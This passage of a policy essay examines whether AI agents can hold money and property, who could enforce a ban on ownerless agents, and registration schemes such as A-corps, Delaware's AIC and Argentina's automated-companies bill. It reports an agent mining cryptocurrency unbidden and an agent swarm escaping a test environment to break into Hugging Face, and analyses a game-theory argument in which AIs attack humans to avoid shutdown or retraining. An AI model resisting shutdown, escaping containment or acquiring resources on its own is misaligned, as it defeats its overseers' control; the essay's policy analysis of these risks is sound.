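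The main argument on the other side is that money helps with almost any goal, so an agent with a long job has a reason to acquire some even if nobody trained it to value money. Marino and Juels mention a case in which Alibaba researchers found that an agent had begun mining cryptocurrency without being told to. That shows it can happen, but one case is little evidence of how often it does. The agents in Regmi and colleagues' town mostly left their windfall alone, but that isn't strong evidence against the argument either, because they had no long job that the money would have helped with.

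As of 2026, human profit is the better explanation for most agent-held money, but the two explanations become harder to separate over time. The developer with the forgotten wallet wanted a profit at first, but no human is seeking the $40,000 anymore. The agent may not want it in any meaningful sense either, yet it will keep following his old instructions until someone stops it or the money runs out.

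## Who could enforce a ban on AI agents, and where would it leak?

The developer of the agent with the forgotten $40,000 isn't paying attention, so only the firms the agent deals with could stop it. These are the firms that move its money, issue its stablecoins, rent it a server or supply its model. If the agent works through a company, the registry that recorded the company might also be able to act. Most of the firms have a lawful business to protect, which helped past campaigns that targeted chokepoints, but it is much less clear that they could tell a forbidden agent from a permitted one.

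### Banks and card networks

A bank can see the account holder's name, every payment in and out, and usually something about the device that logs in. According to FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), American banks already have to verify each person's identity as far as is reasonable when they open an account, keep a record of the information used, and check the name against government lists of suspected terrorists.

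A service ban would also make the bank ask whether an agent runs the account and for whom, and repeat the question over time, because an agent can lose its human long after the account is opened. As a rough precedent, American states make banks hand over the money in accounts whose owners have been out of touch for several years. But an account run by an agent might never look abandoned, since the agent keeps making payments. A bank could instead ask each customer once a year to confirm that they still want the agent, and block it if nobody answers. That would probably catch a forgotten account, but not one held by a nominee who is paid $50 a month and would confirm every year.

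For commercial reasons, card networks have begun to label payments made by agents. In 2025 Mastercard announced a scheme that links a registered agent to a customer's card. Visa published a method for agents to identify themselves with a digital signature, so that shops can tell real customers' agents from malicious bots. A ban could make such labels compulsory. An agent acting for nobody would need a nominee or an inattentive owner to use a card, or it could avoid cards and pay in stablecoins.

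### Exchanges and stablecoin issuers

An exchange identifies its customers much as a bank does. A stablecoin issuer can identify fewer people but see more payments. FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) explains that an issuer can watch every transfer of its token on a public blockchain, but a self-custody wallet appears there only as an address. Issuers identify the customers who buy or redeem tokens directly with them, typically exchanges and institutions, while everyone else gets the tokens from another holder.

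The United States treats stablecoin issuers as money transmitters, which have lighter identification duties than banks but must collect customers' details for transfers above $3,000. In June 2026, FinCEN and four other regulators proposed identification rules closer to those for banks, as required by the GENIUS Act, the 2025 law on stablecoins. The rules would cover only people who have an account with the issuer. According to American Banker's *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*, the regulators provisionally rejected a wider duty as unfeasible. Issuers would therefore not have to identify an agent that receives stablecoins from another wallet.

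The sanctions duties would reach further. The Treasury's April proposal on blocking transfers would cover transfers between people who never deal with the issuer, and would take effect a year after the Treasury finalizes it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). In August the Treasury also proposed extending liability under the Act to exchanges, though Sanneh's *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net* (2026) reports that this raised new questions about stablecoins issued abroad.

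Rules on stablecoin reserves and redemption are further along. *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) reports that the OCC, the main regulator of national banks, finished its rule on October 21. The rule takes effect on January 18, 2027, but leaves money laundering and sanctions to a separate rule.

American issuers are becoming legally required to be able to freeze an agent's coins, but none of these rules would require them to do so merely because the agent has no owner. A service ban would have to add that requirement and give issuers some way to know when an agent has no owner.

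European rules come closer to requiring checks on the wallet itself. Since the end of 2024, exchanges in the EU have had to assess whether a customer owns or controls a self-custody wallet when they handle a transfer of more than €1,000 to or from it. Britain lets exchanges decide, based on the risk, whether to ask for details. Neither rule was written for agents or would necessarily expose one. For example, the developer of the forgotten agent could send its $40,000 to an exchange and truthfully say that the wallet was his.

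The biggest gap is payments between self-custody wallets. FATF's standards don't explicitly cover them, because the standards generally place duties on intermediaries and these payments have none. Companies that only supply wallet software also fall outside the standards. An agent that can pay its host directly in stablecoins may never need an exchange, and FATF admits that data on such purchases is limited.

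The agent could also choose a token that nobody can freeze. FATF suggests that sanctioned Iranian groups may move to DAI because it has no freeze function, after a series of freezes hit Tether's USDT in mid-2025. This option is limited, because stablecoins backed by ordinary currency made up 95% of the $316 billion stablecoin market in October 2025, and an agent would probably receive most of its earnings in one of those.

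### Cloud hosts and model developers

Unlike a bank, a cloud host can switch an agent off. It can see who rents each machine, how they pay, how heavily the processors are used and which network addresses the machine contacts. It normally doesn't look at what the customer is running, which could be a website, a trading agent or two hundred office assistants. American hosts may not serve people on sanctions lists, but they have no general duty to identify customers as banks do. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify customers' identities, but only for foreign customers.

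A service ban would have to extend such checks to everyone and require hosts to ask whom each agent acts for. A company that resells server space might truthfully answer that it doesn't know. Hosts are getting better tools for shutting agents down. Blycha and colleagues mention a system that Nvidia launched in September 2026, which confines each agent to a sealed compartment and can quarantine one that tries to leave. But the host still has to know which agents to isolate. An agent that one host turns away also needs only one other host to accept it, and a small host abroad has as little to lose as the provincial banks that kept serving Russian importers.

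Model developers can see the most of what an agent does. When a developer runs a model on its own servers, it can read what the agent receives and writes, which would often show that the agent is trading or paying bills. It also knows which account pays for the model. The EU's AI Act and a 2025 California law require developers of the most powerful models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents, but neither law requires them to find out who an agent is spending money for.

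A ban could require that, and could also require developers to suspend any agent that handles money if no identified person has confirmed its instructions for, say, six months. This would deal with the forgotten wallet. But developers would have to monitor a lot of private business to find a few ownerless agents, and companies that resell access to models would often stand between the developers and the agents. Developers also can't monitor models that people download and run themselves.

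### Two identical payments

Suppose two wallets each pay a host $12 in stablecoins for a day's server time. One belongs to an agent that Nadia set up yesterday to compare flight prices, and the other belongs to the forgotten agent. For each payment, the ledger records only two addresses, an amount and a time. A longer history might not help much, because plenty of people will leave a useful agent alone for months. The difference is whether a person is still responsible for the agent, and the payment doesn't show that. A test purchase could expose a software pirate's bank, and a power bill could expose a mine, but neither method has an obvious equivalent here.

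An incident in July 2026 shows how little an agent's behaviour may reveal about who is responsible for it. Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, announced on July 16 that a swarm of agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment. About 700 agents had carried out the attack, all from one large developer that came forward. A few hundred agents from unconnected developers might have taken much longer to trace.

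The usual proposal is to give agents identifiers. Nadia's agent could attach a signed credential to its payment, stating that it acts for a customer of a named firm, may spend up to $200, and loses its authority on Friday. The host would check the signature, then confirm with the firm that Nadia hadn't withdrawn permission. Blycha and colleagues want to go further, with a registry that ties every agent to at least one identified legal person and a "legal kill switch" to revoke its authority. They argue that organisations should admit only registered agents.

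Identifiers work well for agents whose owners want others to trust them. Payments without an identifier are harder to handle. One might come from an ownerless agent, but it might equally come from Nadia paying by hand, or from an ordinary program that nobody would call an agent. If the host accepts these payments, the forgotten agent can keep paying, but if it refuses them, people have to prove that they are people. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework among their scheme's limits, and this is probably the most important limit for enforcing a ban.

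### What the AI AGENT Act would require

The most developed American bill on registering AI agents is about shopping. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released a draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill on July 21. The draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), would give users of large online platforms the right to choose an agent to act for them. A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million American customers in any month of the past year. The bill calls these agents "custodial user agents" and defines them as software with a user's express, limited and revocable authorisation.

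Anyone offering such an agent, or running one only for themselves, would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before the agent could use the platforms' special interfaces. The FTC could let providers vouch for themselves when they register, and it or an approved certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate them. Agents would have to keep real-time records, avoid acting against their users, and get a user's express permission before passing authority to another company's agent. The FTC could cancel the registration of a provider whose agents broke these rules.

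The Office of Senator Warner (2026) describes the result as a registry of "trusted, secure AI agents", and CyberScoop describes it as a list people could use to establish human ownership. As drafted, the registry mainly lists providers. It might show that a known company offers an agent, but the draft doesn't require a public entry linking each agent to its user.

The draft bill doesn't forbid agents from holding assets, or firms from serving an agent that acts for nobody. A platform "may" deny access to an agent whose provider hasn't registered, but it doesn't have to. Banks, shops and hosts below the size threshold would have no duties under the bill, and neither would the owner of a self-custody wallet. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill also doesn't deal with agents that operate a user's own browser. These agents access a platform the same way a person does, while the bill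 regulates a separate means of access for agents. It also doesn't settle when an agent can bind its user to a contract, or who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority.

Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, doubts that the technology is ready even for the bill's purposes. The bill requires records of what agents did, but Goodman argues that no one can yet reliably explain why they did it, and that when many agents interact it may be impossible to trace a bad outcome to one of them. She also worries that the registration requirement assumes a more independent FTC than has existed since the Supreme Court let the president dismiss its commissioners. These are fair objections to a consumer law, but for a ban, explaining an agent's actions matters less than whether someone is responsible for the agent, which a register could record if legislators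 required it.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless both houses pass it first.

### Searching for rare wallets

If most agents carry no identifier, an issuer or exchange would have to guess from their behaviour which ones are ownerless. Even an excellent test would mostly flag the wrong wallets if ownerless ones were rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 of 100 million agent wallets (0.1%) are ownerless, and that a test correctly flags 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 95,000 ownerless wallets and about 1 million that have owners.

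| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownerless | 95,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| With an owner | 999,000 | 98,901,000 | 99,900,000 |

The test flags about 1.09 million wallets, and fewer than one in eleven of these is ownerless. In general, if r is the share of wallets that are ownerless, c the share of those that the test catches and f the rate of false alarms,

share of flags that are right = rc / (rc + (1 − r)f)

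Catching every ownerless wallet would raise the share of correct flags only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would help far more, making almost half the flags correct. Running a second, equally good test on the flagged wallets would leave 90,250 ownerless ones and 9,990 others, provided the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If both tests use the same payment history, an owner who leaves an agent alone for months will probably fail both.

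The harm from a false alarm depends on how the issuer responds. Emailing owners to ask for confirmation is a small nuisance, and their replies would clear up most of the errors with little effort. Freezing wallets first would lock up the money of nearly a million people who had done nothing wrong, but an issuer at risk of large fines would still be tempted to do it.

The alternative to searching is to require every wallet to be linked to a named person in advance. FATF calls this allow-listing. The token's program rejects any transfer unless both addresses are on an approved list. FATF describes a planned Swiss-franc stablecoin that would work this way, with banks and exchanges verifying the people behind self-custody wallets. Most issuers, including Tether, instead block particular addresses after the fact.

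An allow-list would shut out the forgotten agent unless its developer had registered the wallet before he lost interest, so registrations would have to expire. If 2% of the owners in the example never registered, about 2 million lawful wallets would also lose access, twice as many as the test wrongly flagged. FATF warns that allow-lists may drive away users who want privacy. Those users could move to a token without a list, and so could ownerless agents. Even with an allow-list, a nominee could register an agent's wallet.

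### Argentina's companies without humans

Company registries know only what the law requires founders to disclose, and those requirements vary widely. In November 2025, Britain's registry began to require identity checks for new directors and controlling owners, and British companies already needed at least one human director. The United States moved the other way in March 2025, when the Treasury exempted American companies from a recent requirement to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. A ban could require registries to refuse or dissolve any company that no human controls. But as with Bayern's company without members, a single registry that accepts such companies may be enough to provide a way around the ban.

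Argentina might provide one. In May 2026 President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace the 1972 general companies law. It would create "automated companies" that algorithms or AI can run without employees, and would recognise decentralised autonomous organisations. A lawyer at the advisory firm BDO said it would be the first law of its kind in the world (Pollio, 2026, *Milei looks to lay the foundations to create ‘non-human companies’*).

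The bill relies on people more than its publicity suggests. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) reports that even its most autonomous format, which is based on a blockchain, needs a human legal representative for anything that requires a person's signature. It also needs a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation, and a human compliance officer wherever money laundering rules apply. If the promoter's liability stops at formation, it may be of little use to someone the company harms years later.

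Pablo Serdán, a lawyer whom Pollio interviewed, says an automated company would pay for damage out of its own assets, so if it had $100,000 and caused $400,000 of damage, the victim would bear the other $300,000. Victims of ordinary limited companies face the same problem, but courts can disqualify or prosecute a human director, which they can't do to an algorithm. Serdán adds that the victim would need a court order just to see the code that caused the damage.

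The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected more broadly that removing a clearly accountable human from a company's decisions creates the kind of liability gap that corporate law exists to prevent. Milei had compared his plan to the Dutch East India Company. Harari replied that what mattered most in that company's history was its destruction of Jayakarta, a port it burned in 1619 before ruling the region as a private empire. He warned that Buenos Aires could become a "new Batavia". Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, agreed, writing that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop.

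Milei answered that a defined legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate, because officials could deal with a named structure instead of hidden, unaccountable software. His deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, told senators in June there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe, according to *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (Ybarra, 2026).

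Milei has a point, since registration gave the Emirates the names and ledgers of hawala brokers, which India's ban did not provide. But as with hawala, people who want secrecy would have little reason to register. A named structure also helps a regulator only if someone behind it can pay or be punished, which is what Harari was asking about.

The government has since made a concession. Senators resumed work on the bill on August 11 (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026). Nine days later, El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported that Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party in the Senate, had announced an amendment requiring every automated company to have a responsible human or legal person. The newspaper concluded that this would rule out a company with no human involvement. The bill was still in committee at the time.

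The words "or legal person" leave some doubt about that conclusion. Bullrich said the company's management would have to include at least a legal person competent to supervise the automated systems, and a company is a legal person. Unless the final text requires the chain of supervision to end with a human, one automated company could conceivably supervise another, just as Bayern's two LLCs could own each other.

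If the bill passes, other countries will have to decide how to treat these companies. Their banks could refuse to serve any company that can't name a human owner. But when a bank can't find a human who owns or controls a customer, international standards let it record a senior manager instead. An Argentine company could offer its human representative, and the bank would record that person's name without learning whether they make any of the company's decisions.

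Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has suggested that an international ban may be needed. If only one country bans AI-run companies, they may move elsewhere, as bitcoin miners did when China banned them. But an international ban would be hard to achieve. Milei's government in Argentina is offering these companies a home precisely because other countries don't, and the more countries join a ban, the more business the remaining ones can hope to attract. Even without Argentina's agreement, a smaller group of countries with the largest banks and stablecoin issuers could make such companies much less useful.

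### Models that anyone can download

Governments and developers cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, even if they all agree to. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, the developer can no longer see what users' copies are doing or suspend them. Users can also retrain the model, which might remove its tendency to stop when no human has confirmed its instructions.

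Running a model still takes hardware, and the amount of memory is easy to estimate:

memory ≈ number of weights × bytes per weight

A model with 30 billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, needs about 15 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with 671 billion weights that anyone can download. At the same compression, R1 needs about 336 gigabytes, so running it takes a server with several specialised chips or an unusually expensive desktop computer. Smaller models tend to be less capable, so an agent that has to cover its own costs may need the larger machine.

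Downloadable models are a more serious problem for a control ban than for the search for ownerless agents. If a developer runs an agent on a home computer, someone owns the computer and pays the electricity bill. That person could be breaching a control ban, but no host or model company would be able to notice. An agent that has lost its owner usually has to rent a machine, so a host could still cut it off. Research cited by Blycha and colleagues suggests that models may become able to copy themselves without a data centre. If they do, hosts will be less able to stop ownerless agents, and enforcers will have to rely mainly on whoever the agent pays.

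## Would registered ownership be easier to police than a ban?

Hosts and banks struggle to find ownerless agents partly because such agents have no lawful way to identify themselves. A legislature could provide one by letting AI systems, or companies they run, hold assets openly on a register. Some supporters think an AI with property would behave better because it would have something to lose. Others mainly want officials to have a name to look up and a fund to seize when an agent does harm.

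### A game between humans and AIs

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue for the first view using a two-player game between humans and AIs. They consider future AIs that are roughly as capable as people, can plan, and pursue some goals their developers didn't intend. A company would want to shut down or retrain such an AI, and the law would back the company. The AI could foresee this and might do better to strike first.

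Each side can either hold back or attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently. The table gives invented payoffs, with the AIs' listed first.

| What happens | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 1,000 and 1,000 |
| Only the AIs attack | 5,000 and 0 | 5,000 and 0 |
| Only the humans attack | 0 and 5,000 | 0 and 5,000 |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 and 3,000 | More than 5,000 each |

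Without trade, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. If the humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the humans hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both held back.

A peace treaty wouldn't help, because no court could enforce it once one side had won. A law against deleting AIs might not help either. It would benefit AIs at humans' expense, so the AIs would expect humans to repeal it.

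Courts can enforce small bargains, such as a vaccine design in exchange for computing time. Salib and Goldstein suppose each bargain is worth 3 units to each side. After 1,667 bargains, each side would have gained 5,001 units, more than it could have won by attacking. For such bargains to be worthwhile, AIs would need the right to make contracts, to own what they earn, and to sue anyone who harms them or damages their property.

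Trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a side that expects an attack still does best to attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant these rights before AIs are dangerous, to show that humans intend to trade.

### Patience, and something to sell

The result depends on patience more than Salib and Goldstein allow. They say that if the players valued the future less, trade would simply need more rounds to win. That is true only up to a point. If δ is the weight on the next bargain, as in the hawala example, an endless series of bargains is worth

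3/(1 − δ)

This exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At 0.999 the whole series is worth 3,000, so attacking is worth more however long the trade could last. The real figures might be much more favourable to trade, since millions of bargains could happen at once. But an AI that expected its developer to replace it next year would have little future trade to protect.

The game also assumes that AIs will keep wanting something from people. Salib and Goldstein illustrate why they might with a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still saves money by paying an accountant $300, because her half-hour is worth $500. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might hire people to maintain its servers even if it could do the job better, because people don't run on chips. An AI short of energy would have less reason to, because people need energy to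 live. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails once resources have changed hands and people's labour has no value to AIs.

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, does not rely on that assumption. He argues that property is safe mainly because taking it from one group makes everyone else's less secure. Alaska has about $1 trillion of wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could take it by amending the constitution or winning a war, but if they did, people everywhere would stop investing for fear of being next. If AIs held property under the same law as humans, any AI that helped to rob humans would have to worry about other AIs taking its own property. This would be true even if humans did no work and lived entirely on their investments.

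Assadi also sees a commercial benefit in letting AIs keep their wages. A company would recover its training costs only from AIs that chose to repay it, so it would have more reason to build AIs that shared its aims.

His argument depends on there being many AIs, none strong enough to win alone. He puts the chance of a runaway burst of software self-improvement, which could produce a single dominant AI, at 5–10%, though he calls the evidence extremely noisy. AIs that could coordinate perfectly also wouldn't need property law to keep the peace among themselves. Assadi doubts that AIs could coordinate this well, because even rational parties have trouble proving what they know and committing themselves to future actions.

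A more serious problem is that societies have often taken property from one group while protecting everyone else's. Assadi discusses the expulsion of the Cherokees, which he thinks was costly for the United States, and the colonisation of Tasmania, which he considers the most plausible case of total expropriation that benefited those who carried it out. The slave states of the American South also protected planters' property for generations while denying enslaved people any. AIs could likewise take humans' property while protecting their own. Assadi replies that denying rights to every AI would make the division between humans and AIs more obvious, which is fair. He also argues that mixed groups of humans and AIs are just as natural a coalition as groups of AIs alone, but this is a guess.

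### Would property make AIs more powerful?

An AI with a legal right to its earnings could spend them on more computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein argue that the effect depends on how strong the AI already is. If it is too weak to escape human control, they think extra money will make little difference. If it could defeat humanity without risk, it doesn't need the money. Between these extremes, they expect conflict anyway, so at worst granting rights could delay it.

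They concede that a delay could make the conflict worse if the AI used the time and money to become unbeatable. To prevent this, they would attach duties to the rights. For example, an AI could not buy weapons, nor could it improve its own abilities without human oversight. It might also have to keep records of how it used computing power.

This answer depends on the claim that conflict is otherwise practically certain. If developers have a reasonable chance of keeping such AIs under control without granting rights, making the AIs rich adds a risk. Breaches of the duties would also be no easier to detect than breaches of a ban.

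Salib and Goldstein argue more convincingly that a capable AI could gather resources without any rights, for instance by persuading people to help it. But with legal title, it could also use the courts to collect debts and recover stolen coins, which would make a large fortune easier to build and keep.

### The A-corp: owned by humans, run by AIs

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a more limited form of ownership through an "algorithmic corporation", or "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its founders would have to disclose its owners, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was publicly recorded.

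Each A-corp would have a secret digital key. Any AI with the key could spend the company's money and sign its contracts. It could also issue narrower permissions to other AIs, such as one to make purchases of up to $100. A bank would check each permission against a public register in a fraction of a second. The law would treat anything an AI did with the key or a valid permission as the company's own act. If seventeen copies of a model had worked on a task that went wrong, the victim would sue the company without needing to know which copy was at fault.

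The owners would normally risk only what they had invested. Courts could hold them liable for more if they had underfunded the company or used it for fraud. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach proposes a similar bargain, with limited liability as the incentive to register.

The A-corp gives officials a fund to seize, but it gives the AI less of a stake than Salib and Goldstein's game requires, because the human owners can close the company and take its money. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that owners might let a successful AI spend part of the money on its own goals, as a kind of salary. An AI could hardly rely on that, because the owners would decide whether to allow it.

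Arbel and colleagues don't think voluntary registration would be enough, because some people harmed by an agent, such as a pedestrian hit by a driverless car, would have had no chance to check its credentials. Some agents would also lie about who they were, and some businesses would prefer not to ask. So they think agents acting in public would eventually have to register, and businesses would have to check that they had. A business that failed to check might share the liability for any harm.

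At that point the scheme includes a service ban, because firms must turn away agents that have no registered company behind them. Unlike a plain service ban, it gives developers a lawful alternative, much as Danes with hidden foreign accounts could keep the money and pay tax on it. That should reduce the number of hidden agents. But the proposal adds no identity checks for people who buy things for themselves, so an unregistered agent would only have to pass as a person to get service.

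The same three scholars, summarizing the proposal in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), object that Argentina's bill would make an automated company pay for harm without providing for the keys and ownership records a victim would need to find the right company.

### Delaware's proposed AIC

Delaware, where more than a million businesses have registered, may test something similar. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) set out the plan on July 14 in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state, and John Nay runs Norm Ai, which is leading the work on the framework.

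An AI agent would manage the day-to-day affairs of an artificial intelligence company, or AIC. At the agent's direction, the AIC could own and sell property, take on debts and go to court. It would have to log its activities. Its single member, a person or another entity, would have to fund it adequately, and would be liable for its debts only if they failed to do so or used the AIC for fraud or a wilful breach of the law.

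AICs could operate only in a sandbox, a supervised trial with special rules. A committee including the secretary of state, the attorney general and the chief justice of the state's supreme court would decide which to admit. Each AIC would have to tell the people it dealt with that it was a test, that the state did not endorse it, when the test would end and how to complain. Officials could suspend it or ask a court to dissolve it. AICs could not engage in banking, and the programme would end after 30 months.

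In July the AIC was still a proposal, and Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez were inviting companies to help develop it. Stan (2026) points out in *Delaware AIC* that the official who would run the programme had written the plan with the founder of the firm building it. The committee's other members therefore matter more, since they would have to be willing to reject applicants.

A trial of this kind could produce evidence that is now missing, such as how often AICs run out of money or harm someone they can't compensate. It would produce less evidence about evasion, because the committee would admit only applicants willing to be supervised.

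The plan also leaves some doubt about who would answer for the agent. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing AI. She observes that for two thousand years, non-human legal persons such as corporations, Hindu idols and Islamic endowments have acted through human officeholders who could be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AIC's member might play that role, but Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe a duty to fund the company, not to supervise its agent. The member can also be another company, which leaves the same gap as Argentina's amendment.

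### A Roman fund with limited liability

Roman law limited a slaveholder's liability for a business run by an enslaved person, even though the enslaved person could legally own nothing. The slaveholder let them run the business with a fund called the *peculium*, which still belonged to the slaveholder. Creditors could ordinarily sue the slaveholder only up to the value of the fund, minus anything the enslaved person owed him. If he had authorised the deal himself, he was liable for all of it. Money he had dishonestly withdrawn still counted as part of the fund.

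Legal scholars, including Ugo Pagallo, have suggested a digital peculium for AI, modeled on the property that Roman masters let enslaved people manage. The comparison concerns only how the law divides title, control and liability. Enslaved people were human beings whom the law wronged, and their history doesn't settle what, if anything, people owe to AI systems.

A digital peculium could operate under non-recognition rules like those in Idaho and Utah, because a human or an ordinary company would hold title throughout. A state could therefore limit the liability of agents' owners without making AI a legal person. But creditors would need to know whose fund it was and how much it held, so a register would still be useful.

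### Ten companies instead of one

Limited liability encourages owners to divide their assets. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises a paper in which Claudio Zucca, of the European Investment Bank, points out that AI entities cost almost nothing to create. An owner can therefore split one business into many small ones until capital requirements become ineffective.

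Suppose the law requires each company to hold capital equal to 10% of its yearly revenue, and a developer has ten agents that each earn $100,000 a year. If one company runs them all, it must hold $100,000, so it could pay in full for an accident that cost $80,000. If each agent has its own company, the developer sets aside the same total, but the victim can recover only the $10,000 held by the company responsible, and the other nine keep operating. Even with two agents in each company, the victim could recover only $20,000.

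Arbel and colleagues expect cost and inconvenience to discourage owners from registering many companies, and note that AT&T hasn't set up millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But the taxi owner in Walkovszky v. Carlton, a 1966 New York case they cite, did so on a smaller scale. He divided his cabs among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance, and the state's highest court refused to hold him personally liable to an injured pedestrian on the facts alleged. Software could make the paperwork for a thousand companies trivial, so Zucca's worry seems justified.

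A fixed minimum, such as $100,000 per company, would make splitting expensive, but it would also keep out small businesses. The developer of the forgotten wallet began with $500, so he would have stayed off the register under that rule. If registering had been free, he might well have done it, and officials could have looked up his name two years later.

Zucca also warns that many companies may run the same model, so a single defect could cause harm through all of them at once. Insurance normally works by pooling risks that are unlikely to occur together, but failures from a shared defect would be likely to. A common insurance rule requires enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. A shared failure expected once in 500 years could fall outside that limit, and a developer who made it less likely would then get no reduction in required capital.

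He proposes combining the liabilities of all entities under common control, and making model developers pay for harm that defects in their models cause. In the example, the victim could then recover the full $80,000 from the ten companies together. This depends on knowing that one person controls all ten. The A-corp's ownership records would help if they were accurate, but a developer could put each company in a different nominee's name.

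### What stays off the register

A register of AI companies would cover only those that joined it, as registers of hawala brokers do. It is most likely to attract developers who want to sign contracts, open bank accounts and limit their losses. It could still make enforcement easier, because investigators could concentrate on the agents that remained outside. It might also keep some harmless trade from becoming a black market, which is what happened to the tobacco trade in American prisons. But a state would still need a rule for assets that agents controlled outside the register, and that rule might only be to refuse to recognize the agents' ownership.

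In the American South before the Civil War, enslaved people held property that the law said they couldn't own. The historian Dylan Penningroth, in his 2003 book *The Claims of Kinfolk*, describes how they acquired pigs, poultry, cattle and sometimes horses and wagons. Many raised animals or grew crops in the time left after their assigned work. Slaveholders often allowed this, partly because people who produced some of their own food cost less to feed.

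Much of the evidence comes from a federal commission that Congress set up in 1871 to compensate loyal Southerners for goods the Union army had taken. Some claimants were former slaves. They had no deeds, so relatives, neighbours and sometimes former slaveholders testified that everyone had known who owned the animals. Claimants had a financial reason to exaggerate, and those who reached the commission weren't typical of enslaved people. But the commission questioned their witnesses and paid some of the claims, so the government eventually accepted that enslaved people had owned things the law said they couldn't.

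Some laws had gone further than not recognizing ownership. South Carolina's slave code of 1740 banned enslaved people from keeping livestock for their own benefit, and animals kept in violation could be seized. Many kept animals anyway, because the people best placed to enforce the ban often didn't want to.

Because enslaved people were denied title, their possession was never secure, even where everyone agreed on who the owner was. A slaveholder could take a cow, or sell the person who had raised it, and the victim had no right to sue.

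If the law refused to recognise AI ownership, agents would probably still control assets, much as enslaved people controlled property that the law did not recognise as theirs. An agent would need less cooperation from others, because a blockchain payment requires only a valid signature. An enslaved person with an unrecorded cow depended on neighbours who remembered whose it was and were willing to say so.
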